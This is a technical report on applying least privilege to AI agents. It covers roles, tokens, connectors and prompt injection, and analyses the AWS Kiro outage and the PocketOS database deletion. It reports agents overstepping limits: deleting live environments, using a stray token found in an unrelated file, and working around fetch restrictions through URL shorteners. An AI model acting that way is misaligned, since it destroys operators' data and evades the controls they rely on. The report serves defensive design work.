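# Least privilege for AI deployments: roles, read-only access, connectors and managed identities

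## What least privilege means and what an AI agent changes

Least privilege is the computer security rule that people and programs should have only the access they need for their work, and only for as long as they need it. For example, a payroll clerk can open salary records but not the company's source code, and a program that prints invoices can read them but not delete them.

Organisations now have to apply the rule to AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database search or an email account, which chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Such tools have multiplied quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a widely used standard that AI applications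 use to find and call outside tools and data. A growing share of the tools counted take actions.

### The rule as Saltzer and Schroeder stated it

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for shared computers. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage an accident or error can do, reduces the number of privileged programs that can interfere with one another, and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege.

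An airline, for example, can divide authority over its passenger records. A reservations clerk can make or cancel a booking for a passenger whose name the clerk can supply, but cannot print the whole passenger list. A police request for the list has to go to a manager.

The 1975 paper mainly discusses accidents and errors, but the same limit also works against an attacker because it does not depend on why a program misbehaves. If a program can only read invoices, neither a bug in it nor an intruder who takes it over can delete them, unless the intruder finds a second weakness somewhere else.

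Two of the other principles matter almost as much for agents. "Fail-safe defaults" means that access starts at nothing and each permission adds to it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this to a list of prohibitions because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks someone, who complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone through, and nobody may notice. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access to every object, since a narrow permission achieves little if some requests skip the check. They offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

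The paper's definition only implies a time limit. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) restates the rule for agents and says explicitly that any extra right needed for one action should expire as soon as that action ends.

### The vocabulary of access

Suppose a company builds an agent that answers staff questions about invoices. A clerk asks which supplier invoices are overdue, and the agent looks them up in the company's accounting service and replies.

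The clerk and the agent are both principals. A principal is anyone or anything that a system can identify and grant access to. Saltzer and Schroeder also called it the unit of accountability, which is a good reason to give the agent its own identity. If the agent and the nightly backup program share an identity, no one can tell from the accounting service's log which of them deleted a record.

Authentication establishes who a principal is, and authorization determines what that principal may do. Security people distinguish them because a system can get one right and the other wrong. For example, the accounting service may correctly verify that a request came from the invoice agent, but it should still refuse the request if the agent isn't permitted to make it.

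With role-based access control (RBAC), administrators usually grant permissions to a named role and assign principals to it, rather than set permissions for each principal separately. An "invoice reader" role might only allow its holders to view invoices, while an "invoice manager" role also allows changes and payments. Roles are simple to manage but coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions stay the same when they should vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

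The invoice agent is a program with no employee login, so it uses a service account, which is an account for programs. The agent's software proves what it may do by presenting a token, a string of characters. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, much like a cinema ticket. The token's scope defines which actions or resources it covers. Many tokens come from OAuth, the standard by which a user or administrator grants an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. Cloud platforms can also issue tokens to a program through a managed identity, so developers don't have to store a secret.

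Surapani and colleagues point out that a typical scope such as `files.read` does not specify the task's purpose, which documents are relevant or when the task ends. A scope for reading invoices would let the agent fetch a confidential legal bill as easily as an overdue one from the stationery supplier.

### The path of one agent action

The clerk types the question into an application that has already authenticated them. The application passes the question to the model, along with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the accounting service directly. Instead, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool ("search invoices") and supplies arguments (status: overdue). An ordinary program, the runtime, reads the call, attaches the credential (here, the service account's token) and sends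 the request over a connector, the link between the AI system and the accounting service. The service authenticates the token, checks whether the token permits the search and, if so, returns the matching rows. The runtime adds those rows to the model's input, and the model either answers the clerk or makes another call.

Surapani and colleagues treat the tool call as the moment at which a system should decide on authorization, and they identify six places where software can inspect a call and still block it. Applied to the invoice agent, they look like this:

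| Where the check sits | What it can block | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | A payment call when the clerk only asked a question | Calls that reach the tool by another path |
| In the runtime | A payment call that comes straight after the agent reads an outsider's email | Activity outside that one software framework |
| In a wrapper around a single tool | A search whose arguments name another department's invoices | Side effects hidden inside the tool |
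| In the tool server or gateway, such as an MCP server | A request whose token does not cover payments | The clerk's actual task, and any outsider's text behind the call |
| In the operating system or a sandbox (a closed-off area of the machine) | Access to other files or to the wider network | Whether a given email or payment fits the clerk's request |
| In the accounting service | Any change to an invoice by an account with read permission only | The person for whom the account is acting |

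A check near the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce a decision. A check at the accounting service is hard to get around, but it can often use only the identity of the credential's holder. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

The service itself must check that a record belongs to the caller who asks for it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reported that one of Anthropic's models found a programming interface without this check and exploited it in nine of ten tests. OWASP, which publishes guidance on web security, recommends the check wherever a service accepts a record's identifier and acts on it. Restrictions in a website's buttons and menus do not replace this check, because a program can call the service without using them.

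### Why an instruction in a prompt is not an access check

The table leaves out one obvious safeguard, the agent's standing instructions. The developer can write "never change an invoice" there, and the model will usually comply. But the instruction is only text for the model to read, so it can't stop the runtime from sending a call that changes an invoice if the model produces one.

Surapani and colleagues don't count a prompt, or a model's safety training, as a point of enforcement because compliance is probabilistic. Nobody can prove that a model will follow an instruction for every possible input, and the instruction leaves no record of a decision. They do value training that makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions, and treat it as a first filter that leaves fewer for the enforcement checks to block.

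*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) considers a check that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, and notes that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker can search systematically for inputs that work, so the true figure could well be higher. By contrast, a request that needs a permission the service account does not hold fails every time, however many attempts the attacker makes.

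Before language models existed, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished in a footnote between mechanisms that prevent mistakes and mechanisms that provide protection. They wrote that the first kind is useful but has little value as protection if someone can deliberately bypass it. An instruction in a prompt is a mechanism of the first kind.

### How an agent differs from an ordinary program

Most of this applies to any program that calls a service, but permissions are harder to set for agents, partly because nobody fixes their steps in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An Android developer builds an app for a set purpose and picks its permissions from a list, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. With an agent, the only guide to which permissions it needs is a request in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks a browser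 agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a site where programmers keep code and track work). The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write in the comment box.

The system could clear the agent's context and restart with new permissions, which is secure but loses useful information. Or it could continue and choose the new permissions while text from strangers is still in the context. Developers who cannot predict the agent's tasks are tempted to avoid the problem by granting enough access for all of them at the start. Several research groups are instead building systems that derive permissions from each task.

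An agent can also take instructions from the data it reads. In prompt injection, someone places text in that data which the model follows as an instruction. For example, a supplier could put a line in the notes field of an invoice asking the reader to mark the account as paid. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to the way language models work. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the developer's instructions and the supplier's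 notes. The post concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Developers also cannot simply forbid agents to act on what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent learns to use a tool from its documentation, which is outside text that has to change the agent's behaviour. An agent asked to summarise one GitLab issue may find that the issue depends on another, and sensibly summarise both. This differs from an attack in the source of the new instruction and how far it changes the task, and current agents are poor at identifying the source.

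Prompt injection turns an agent into what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who has less. The name comes from a much older incident, which Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy*. It involved a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in its home directory, so administrators gave it permission to write there. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

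The operating system applied its rules correctly. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler, which had two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to keep them apart. The engineers first added a command for choosing between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for the billing file, which the user did not have.

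Surapani and colleagues trace the same failure through an agent that handles invoices. A user asks it to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a second agent for finance work, but the restriction to reading gets lost. The second agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, so the payment service authenticates it and pays. The service cannot detect that a stranger's email started the chain.

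Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to focus on limiting what a confused model can do. The post cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, while the invoice agent reads a supplier's email, it should be able to do only what the company would let the supplier do. The rule is strict enough to stop the agent from looking up the supplier's account in the ledger while the email is still in its context, even though the clerk may want it to do so.

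When an agent is refused access, it may try a different tool or address to reach its goal, whereas a conventional program reports an error or repeats the request. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, Claude used URL shortening services, which give a web page a second address, to get past limits in its tool for fetching pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but this behavior can occur without an attacker. It strengthens the 1975 case against lists of prohibitions, because whoever writes the list has to anticipate every route. It also means that a working password in a file the agent can open is, in practice, one of the agent's privileges.

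### Five levels at which to narrow access

For an agent, "the least set of privileges" therefore has to cover more than a role on a service account. Surapani and colleagues name five levels at which designers can narrow access.

- **Tools visible.** The invoice agent gets a search tool and no payment tool, so it has no payment call to make.
- **The call.** The system asks whether the current step needs the tool at all. A question about office holidays gives the agent no reason to search invoices.
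- **The arguments.** The search may cover the clerk's own department but not the directors' expenses. For a tool that sends or pays, limits on the recipient and the amount belong here.
- **The data returned.** The service or the runtime removes bank details before the rows reach the model, which cannot leak what it never received.
- **Delegation to other agents.** A second agent that only has to add up totals receives the totals' inputs and no right to write, whatever the first agent holds.

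Most ordinary access control works at the level of tools or whole services. An email tool limited to sending can still send anything to anyone until someone restricts its arguments. In the payment example above, where the first agent's task allowed only reading, access control failed at the delegation level.

Timing matters at every level. A token can remain valid after the task is finished, and Surapani and colleagues observe that a call that is proper as the first step of a task may be improper as the fiftieth. They also identify a gap that remains at all five levels when a system checks each call on its own. An agent may be allowed to read a sensitive file and to send an email, but doing one after the other can leak the file. An assistant can also combine harmless reads of a calendar, a location history and a contact list to work out relationships that no single source reveals. To catch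 either case, a system has to consider what the agent has already read when deciding whether to allow the next call.

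## Roles and administrator accounts: the AWS Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an interruption in Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. An engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which can change running systems as well as write code. Amazon blames the engineer's role, which had too many permissions. Employees who spoke to the Financial Times put more weight on the decision to let an agent act under that role without supervision.

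### What each side reported

The Financial Times published its account in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. An environment is the set of servers, databases and settings that a service runs on. Engineers often delete and rebuild test environments, because rebuilding can be quicker than repairing. If they do this to an environment that customers are using, the service goes down until the rebuild finishes.

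The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. It said the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* differs slightly, saying that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but this engineer's broader permissions let the agent skip that step. In both versions, nobody except the operator had to review the deletion beforehand.

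Amazon published a rebuttal on February 20. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions, left computing, storage and databases untouched, and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters that the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon gave The Stack more detail about the fault, saying that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization before any action unless the user configures it otherwise.

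The Financial Times also described a second incident, involving another of Amazon's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The denial covered only AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon.

Despite the tone of Amazon's rebuttal, both sides agree that Kiro was in use during the December event and that the role was too broad. In the rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption brief without giving a duration, and did not dispute that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The company kept its post-mortem internal, so outsiders can't tell which permission was wrong. They also can't tell whether the engineer approved the deletion when prompted or had configured Kiro not to ask for approval.

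### Could any tool have caused it?

Amazon's main argument is that the same thing "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is correct as a description of access control, since AWS checks whether a role permits a deletion in the same way whether the request comes from a typed command, a script or an agent. Even Gizmodo, which mocks the company's defence, accepts that a person could have made the same error. Ordinary automation can also do far more damage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes a 15-hour AWS outage two months earlier that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon traced that outage to a bug in automation software. A narrower role would have stopped the December deletion regardless of who or what requested it.

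Another tool could have done the same thing, but whoever designs a role also has to consider how likely a mistake is and who would catch it. In *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* (April 2026), AWS explains that an administrator's role can delete any stored file because the administrator uses judgment about what to delete. An agent with the same role works "at machine speed without human judgment". AWS therefore tells customers to create separate roles for agents, with narrower permissions than the equivalent human roles. In one of its examples, an agent analysing storage costs wrongly concludes that production data (data from the systems customers actually use) is unused, and deletes it to save money. This advice is hard to reconcile with Amazon's remark, in the February coverage, that the involvement of AI tools was "a coincidence".

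Speed matters even if the agent is as careful as the engineer. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reported a calculation by Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent's chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37% (Garman said about 35%). An engineer with the same error rate would have about a 99% chance of making ten changes by hand without an error. Real errors are not independent and most do little harm, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, a tool that takes many more actions would make many more errors even at the same error rate per action, which weakens another of Amazon's points, that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

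An agent, unlike an engineer typing commands, is also vulnerable to prompt injection. Nobody has suggested that this happened in December, but a company that lets agents inherit its engineers' roles has to plan for it.

The loss of review is probably the most important difference. Two people think about a change when an engineer writes it and a colleague approves it, but only one does when an agent writes it and the engineer approves it. The engineer may also read the agent's change less closely than one they wrote themselves. If they have told the agent to proceed without asking, nobody has thought about the change. Describing the incidents to the Financial Times, a senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, quotes another Amazon engineer as saying that people rely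 on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". One anonymous engineer's account is weak evidence of how common this is, but Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, so even occasional lapses in review would matter.

The case in Nolan's title resembles the AWS one. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation failed to distinguish real systems from those that were safe to delete, and the agent destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support, and later wrote that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. The loss required both a person's configuration error and the agent's deletion.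 User error and AI error can both occur in such a case, although Amazon's rebuttal presents them as alternatives.

### Four ways to limit an administrator's power

Companies often write a role for a job title and include every permission a person in that job might ever need. A role written for a single task needs fewer permissions. For a service such as Cost Explorer, one role could read logs and settings, another could release a new version, and a third could delete an environment, which few people need to do, and only rarely. An agent looking for a fault would start with the read-only role. AWS advises customers to consider both what an agent needs for its work and how much damage it could do if it acted outside its purpose. It also warns that developers tend to add permissions as an agent gains tools and leave the old ones in place.

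A security team can limit a role with what AWS calls a permission boundary. The holder gets only the permissions that both the role and the boundary allow. If the role allows reading, updating and deleting, and the boundary allows reading and updating, the holder cannot delete. This protects the company when a developer picks a role that is too broad for an agent. AWS also offers session policies, which narrow a role in the same way for a single session or tool. The software has to request them as it runs, so they suit agents that a company builds itself. A developer who uses an off-the-shelf assistant such as Kiro or Claude Code can choose its role in advance but can't make it request a narrower session for each step.

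With **a separate administrator account**, an engineer uses an everyday account for email, writing code and testing, and signs in to a second account only for work that requires power over production. Most mistakes and malicious files turn up during ordinary work, so the harm they can do is limited by the everyday account's permissions. Switching accounts takes time, however, and an engineer who stays signed in as an administrator all day loses this protection. AWS observes that developers often run agents with their administrator credentials unless the company prevents it.

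With **just-in-time elevation**, the engineer has no standing power over production. They request a higher permission for one piece of work, and the system withdraws it automatically after a set time. AWS's sample code for agents, for example, requests temporary credentials that last one hour. That limit restricts a person much more than an agent, which AWS says can make thousands of calls in seconds, so the permission also has to be narrow.

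**Second-person approval** means that someone other than the requester has to agree before anything happens in production. A company can require approval for access or for individual changes, and the choice matters when engineers use agents. If a colleague approves access, the engineer may enter production for an hour, and the colleague never sees what the agent does there. If the colleague has to approve the change, they see a plan stating that the environment will be deleted, and the system carries out only that plan. Approving changes is slower, but it gives someone the chance to stop a deletion that nobody asked for.

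### One engineer, two accounts and a coding agent

Suppose an engineer looks after a company's cost-reporting service. Their everyday account can read production logs and settings and create or delete anything in a test environment. Their administrator account can change or delete anything in production. They ask a coding agent on their laptop to find out why a report shows the wrong totals. The agent concludes that the production environment is damaged and tries to delete and rebuild it.

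| How the engineer runs the agent | What the agent can reach | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday account, with no administrator credentials on the laptop | It can read production and change the test environment | The cloud service refuses it |
| Everyday account, with administrator credentials saved in a readable file | Everything, if it uses the saved credentials | It succeeds if the agent switches credentials |
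| Administrator account | Everything in production | It succeeds, unless the agent asks first and the engineer declines |
| Everyday account, plus one hour's permission to edit report settings | It can also change those settings for an hour | The cloud service refuses it, though a bad edit to the settings would go through |
| Everyday account, with a colleague's approval for each production change | It can change production only through an approved plan | It waits until a colleague has read the plan |

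The agent's instructions and reasoning are the same in every row. Even in the first row, the agent can wreck the test environment, but the engineer can rebuild it without any customer noticing.

The second row is the easiest to overlook. The company has formally separated the two accounts, but both belong to one person and their credentials are saved on one laptop. An agent denied access under the first account can use the saved credentials of the second. If it finds a token, the damage depends on the token's scope, as in the PocketOS deletion of April 2026. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) presents a demonstration tool for Apple computers that encrypts saved AWS credentials with a key held in the computer's security chip, so an agent can't simply read them from the disk.

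Steele's tool also tries to detect whether a person or an agent is asking for credentials. Coding agents usually put identifying information in the settings of any program they launch. Claude Code, for example, includes a session number. The tool passes this information to AWS, which records the engineer, the agent and the session in its activity log. The company can then write a rule that lets the engineer use a role but refuses it to an agent on the same laptop. Steele calls the detection "best-effort" because a malicious agent could launch a program without the identifying information. He intends it more for tracing what happened than for locking agents out.

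AWS offers a similar distinction on the MCP servers it runs. *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers*, a March 2026 AWS post, describes labels that AWS attaches to every request arriving through these servers. A company can use the labels, which the caller cannot forge, to deny deletions by agents while still letting a person with the same role delete. But a coding agent can usually also run commands directly on the laptop, and requests sent that way get no label because they bypass the MCP server. For such an agent, the permissions of the account it uses remain the main protection. AWS announced separate identities for agents in December 2026, but KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* points out that an agent under a broad role can do everything that role allows, whatever its identity is called.

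### What Amazon changed afterwards

After the December event, AWS introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". The Decoder argued that adding these measures only afterwards "sits uneasily" with the claim of simple user error. That seems too strong, since companies often add safeguards after user errors. But the new rule implies that some engineers could previously reach production without a colleague's review, which fits the Financial Times account.

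It is unclear whether the peer review rule would do much to prevent a repeat. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Amazon also wrote of reviewing *access*, and if it meant that literally, a colleague could approve an engineer's session without seeing the agent's plan to delete something.

A later dispute concerned approval rules in Amazon's retail business. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, relayed a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. In March 2026, Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the retail outages under discussion involved such a tool. According to Amazon, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal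 wiki, and the company's systems then let the mistake affect more than it should have.

The AI tool in the retail case needed no access to production because the engineer acted on its advice with their own permissions, so a separate, narrower role for the tool would have made no difference. Narrowing the engineer's role might have limited the effect of the mistake, and a colleague who knew the wiki was out of date might have caught it.

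## Token scope: the PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it used a token that PocketOS had created for a much smaller job. Railway had recovered the data by the following Monday, but the two companies disagreed about whether PocketOS could have given the token fewer permissions.

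### One request, nine seconds

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. PocketOS used Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, and ran the agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a password or key did not match what the system expected.

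The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a service's data on Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the hosting service. The request contained the token, the volume's identifier and the operation name, `volumeDelete`. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held production data. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

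When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume's identifier. A model's explanation of an earlier action is weak evidence of what caused it, though Crane calls the reply a confession. Neither Crane nor Railway has explained how an agent working on staging came to specify a production volume.

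The agent also quoted a standing instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked (git tracks versions of code). The deletion was a request to Railway's API, not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it, although its purpose clearly did. Crane adds that Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from altering production. He does not say whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before running commands.

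The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane, writing on Saturday the 25th, placed it on the previous afternoon and called 23 April the day before the incident. Some summaries give the wrong date, including ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token* (2026), which puts the deletion on the day Crane wrote his post.

That Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in those three months were missing from the restored database, though the payment system was still billing them.

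### Did a narrower token exist?

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains with Railway's command-line tool. Crane says nothing in the process of creating it warned him that it had "blanket authority" over the whole API, including the power to delete volumes. He argues that customers could not limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root", meaning that it had the powers of an unrestricted administrator.

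Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agreeing that the token had far more access than the work required. It was an account token, which was the broadest kind and the easiest to choose. He said that narrower tokens existed, but that the process of creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

Each of them is partly right. Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project and environment, so Crane is wrong about two of his three limits, but he is right about the third. Railway's documentation page *Public API* distinguishes tokens by which part of a customer's account they can reach, and lists none that allows only one operation. Crane therefore could not have created a token that could only change domains.

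It is also unclear whether a project token would have worked for the task. In *Railway CLI rejects newly created tokens for non-interactive CI auth*, a Railway user, andreahlert, told another customer that project tokens support only deployment commands in the CLI, and that full use of the tool from a script requires an account token. Railway itself says in *CLI* that project tokens are for "project-level actions", which may or may not include adding a domain. If andreahlert is right, Railway's CLI required the broad token for scripting anything beyond deployments, and a clearer menu alone would not have helped Crane.

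### What the agent could have done with each kind of access

Railway has four kinds of access. The table shows what would have happened with each if an agent had found the credential and tried to delete the production volume.

| Kind of access | What it reaches | What the agent could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user may do, in every workspace | Delete any volume, as it did |
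| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Delete the production volume, if PocketOS kept it in that workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | With a staging token, damage staging only; with a production token, probably delete the production volume |
| OAuth | The workspaces or projects a user selects, as viewer, member or admin | As a viewer of staging, look at it; as an admin of production, delete the volume |

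A workspace token would have made little difference to a small company that keeps all its projects in one workspace. Railway's *Access groups* tells customers to treat such a token as equivalent to a workspace administrator's access. Railway lets some larger customers hide projects from particular employees, but a workspace token still reaches those projects because it represents the workspace, not a person.

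If PocketOS had used a project token, the result would have depended on which environment it chose. The agent was working on staging, but the token was for managing domains, which customers use to reach the live service, so the correct project token was probably one for production. Railway's documentation does not mention a rule against production tokens deleting production volumes. PocketOS might therefore have followed Railway's advice exactly and still left a token on disk that could delete its database. A limit on which operations the token could perform would have blocked the deletion in either environment.

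OAuth access adds a coarse limit on what the holder may do. According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, an app asks for viewer, member or admin access, and the user picks the workspaces or projects to share. The app never gets more access than the user has, so if it asks a member for admin access, it gets member access. The page lists no scope for domains alone.

OAuth also limits how long a token works. In its instructions for AI agents, Railway says that these access tokens expire after an hour, though an app can ask for permission to renew them. The token in the PocketOS case was long-lived, so it still worked after the job it was created for. A one-hour token left over from an earlier domain change would have expired before the agent found it. Removing stored secrets altogether would offer more protection.

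The same instructions tell agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job. But they tell a coding agent on a user's own computer to use the CLI, which works through the user's login. Railway's published source code for one version of the CLI shows that this login requests administrator access to both workspaces and projects. An agent that follows the instructions no longer needs to search for a stray token, but it may well still be able to delete production.

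Railway also runs an MCP server, which Crane criticised for using the same permission system. Abdelwahab presents it as safer because the user selects which projects to share, the tokens are short-lived and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. His conclusion that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. A fixed set of tools limits what an agent can attempt, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. In September 2026, Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced a command that connects agents to this server through the user's existing CLI login, so the breadth of that login matters here too.

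### Why the API deleted at once

If Crane had deleted the volume himself on Railway's website, the dashboard would have scheduled the deletion and given him 48 hours to cancel it. The API operation that the agent called deleted the volume immediately.

In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer, sungkhum, asked what the company would do about the problem. The reply on Railway's behalf said that deletions from the dashboard had long had a grace period, but that the agent had called a different operation, which had none. Abdelwahab attributes the difference to the API's original users, mostly deployment scripts and other automated programs, which expect an operation to run as soon as they call it.

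The delay therefore protected only one route to the volume, a weakness that complete mediation is meant to prevent in permission checks. Railway's choice was reasonable as long as people used the dashboard and the API served scripts that someone had written and tested beforehand. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, as a person does, but carries them out through the API meant for scripts.

Within days, Railway changed how it handles volume deletions. According to its *Changelog #0288* of 1 May 2026, customers can now reverse a deletion within 48 hours, however it was requested.

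Crane had instead asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggested making the user type the volume's name, or approve the deletion by text message or email. But an agent can easily type a name. A text message would be a better barrier, as long as the agent can't read the user's messages, but it would also stall every script that deletes volumes unattended. Those scripts can run as before with a delay, which is probably why Railway could introduce it so quickly.

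### Why the backups seemed lost

Crane believed that deleting the volume had also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them inside it. He cited Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab said instead that the operation had performed a cascading delete, in which removing one record also removes the records that depend on it, and that this made the backups *look* unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site for every customer, including those who never set up their own backups.

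Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April, in which he reported that Railway's chief executive had told him of the recovery. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. He doesn't say outright which copy Railway used, but the disaster backups are the most likely source.

So a usable copy had existed the whole time, but Crane could not see it. When he wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Without the data, his customers spent a busy Saturday working by hand. A backup that only the provider can find and restore helps preserve the data, but it does much less to prevent disruption to the business.

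Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well, but the protection has gaps. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026), a Railway customer, describes accidentally replacing a database volume on 7 May, two weeks after the incident, and losing all the production data. According to the reply on the forum, customers who *delete* a volume get an emailed link to restore it within 48 hours, but those who *wipe* a volume do not, and customers have to switch on regular backups for each service. Railway's *Backups* still carries the warning that Crane quoted.

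In Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of a common database program, the company recommends three layers of protection:

- **Volume backups** are snapshots of the volume at fixed times. They help when someone damages the data, but wiping the volume destroys them.
- **Point-in-time recovery** keeps a continuous record of changes and can rebuild the database as it stood at any moment in roughly the past four weeks. It builds the restored copy as a separate service and leaves the original alone.
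- **Dumps** are exported copies that the customer makes. Railway advises customers that only dumps kept off-site survive the deletion of a volume or a whole project.

For the off-site copies, the guide suggests a separate storage area on Railway or a store with another company. The choice matters more with agents, because an account token like the one at PocketOS reaches everything the user controls on Railway, and the CLI includes a command for deleting storage areas. An agent with such a token could therefore delete a dump kept in the same account, even if the dump had survived the loss of the volume. For least privilege, a backup is separate only if deleting it takes a credential that the agent does not have and cannot find. The program that makes the backups needs permission to add new files but not to delete old ones.

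The guide also tells customers to practise restoring a dump and to record how long the restore took and how old the dump was. PocketOS learned during the emergency that its own best copy was three months old, and the complete copy took up to three days to arrive.

### A command that refuses to run for agents

On 29 May 2026, Railway (2026) released a set of commands for managing the files inside a volume. Railway states in its documentation that one of them, `railway volume files delete`, "refuses to run when invoked by an AI agent" and that a human must run it.

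This refusal is a direct attempt to give an agent less power than the person whose login it uses, but it covers only a command that deletes individual files. The same page describes `railway volume delete`, which removes an entire volume, as happened at PocketOS, and mentions no such refusal there. That command asks for confirmation, but the caller can add an option to skip it. Railway separately documents a general command that sends any operation to the API with the user's credentials.

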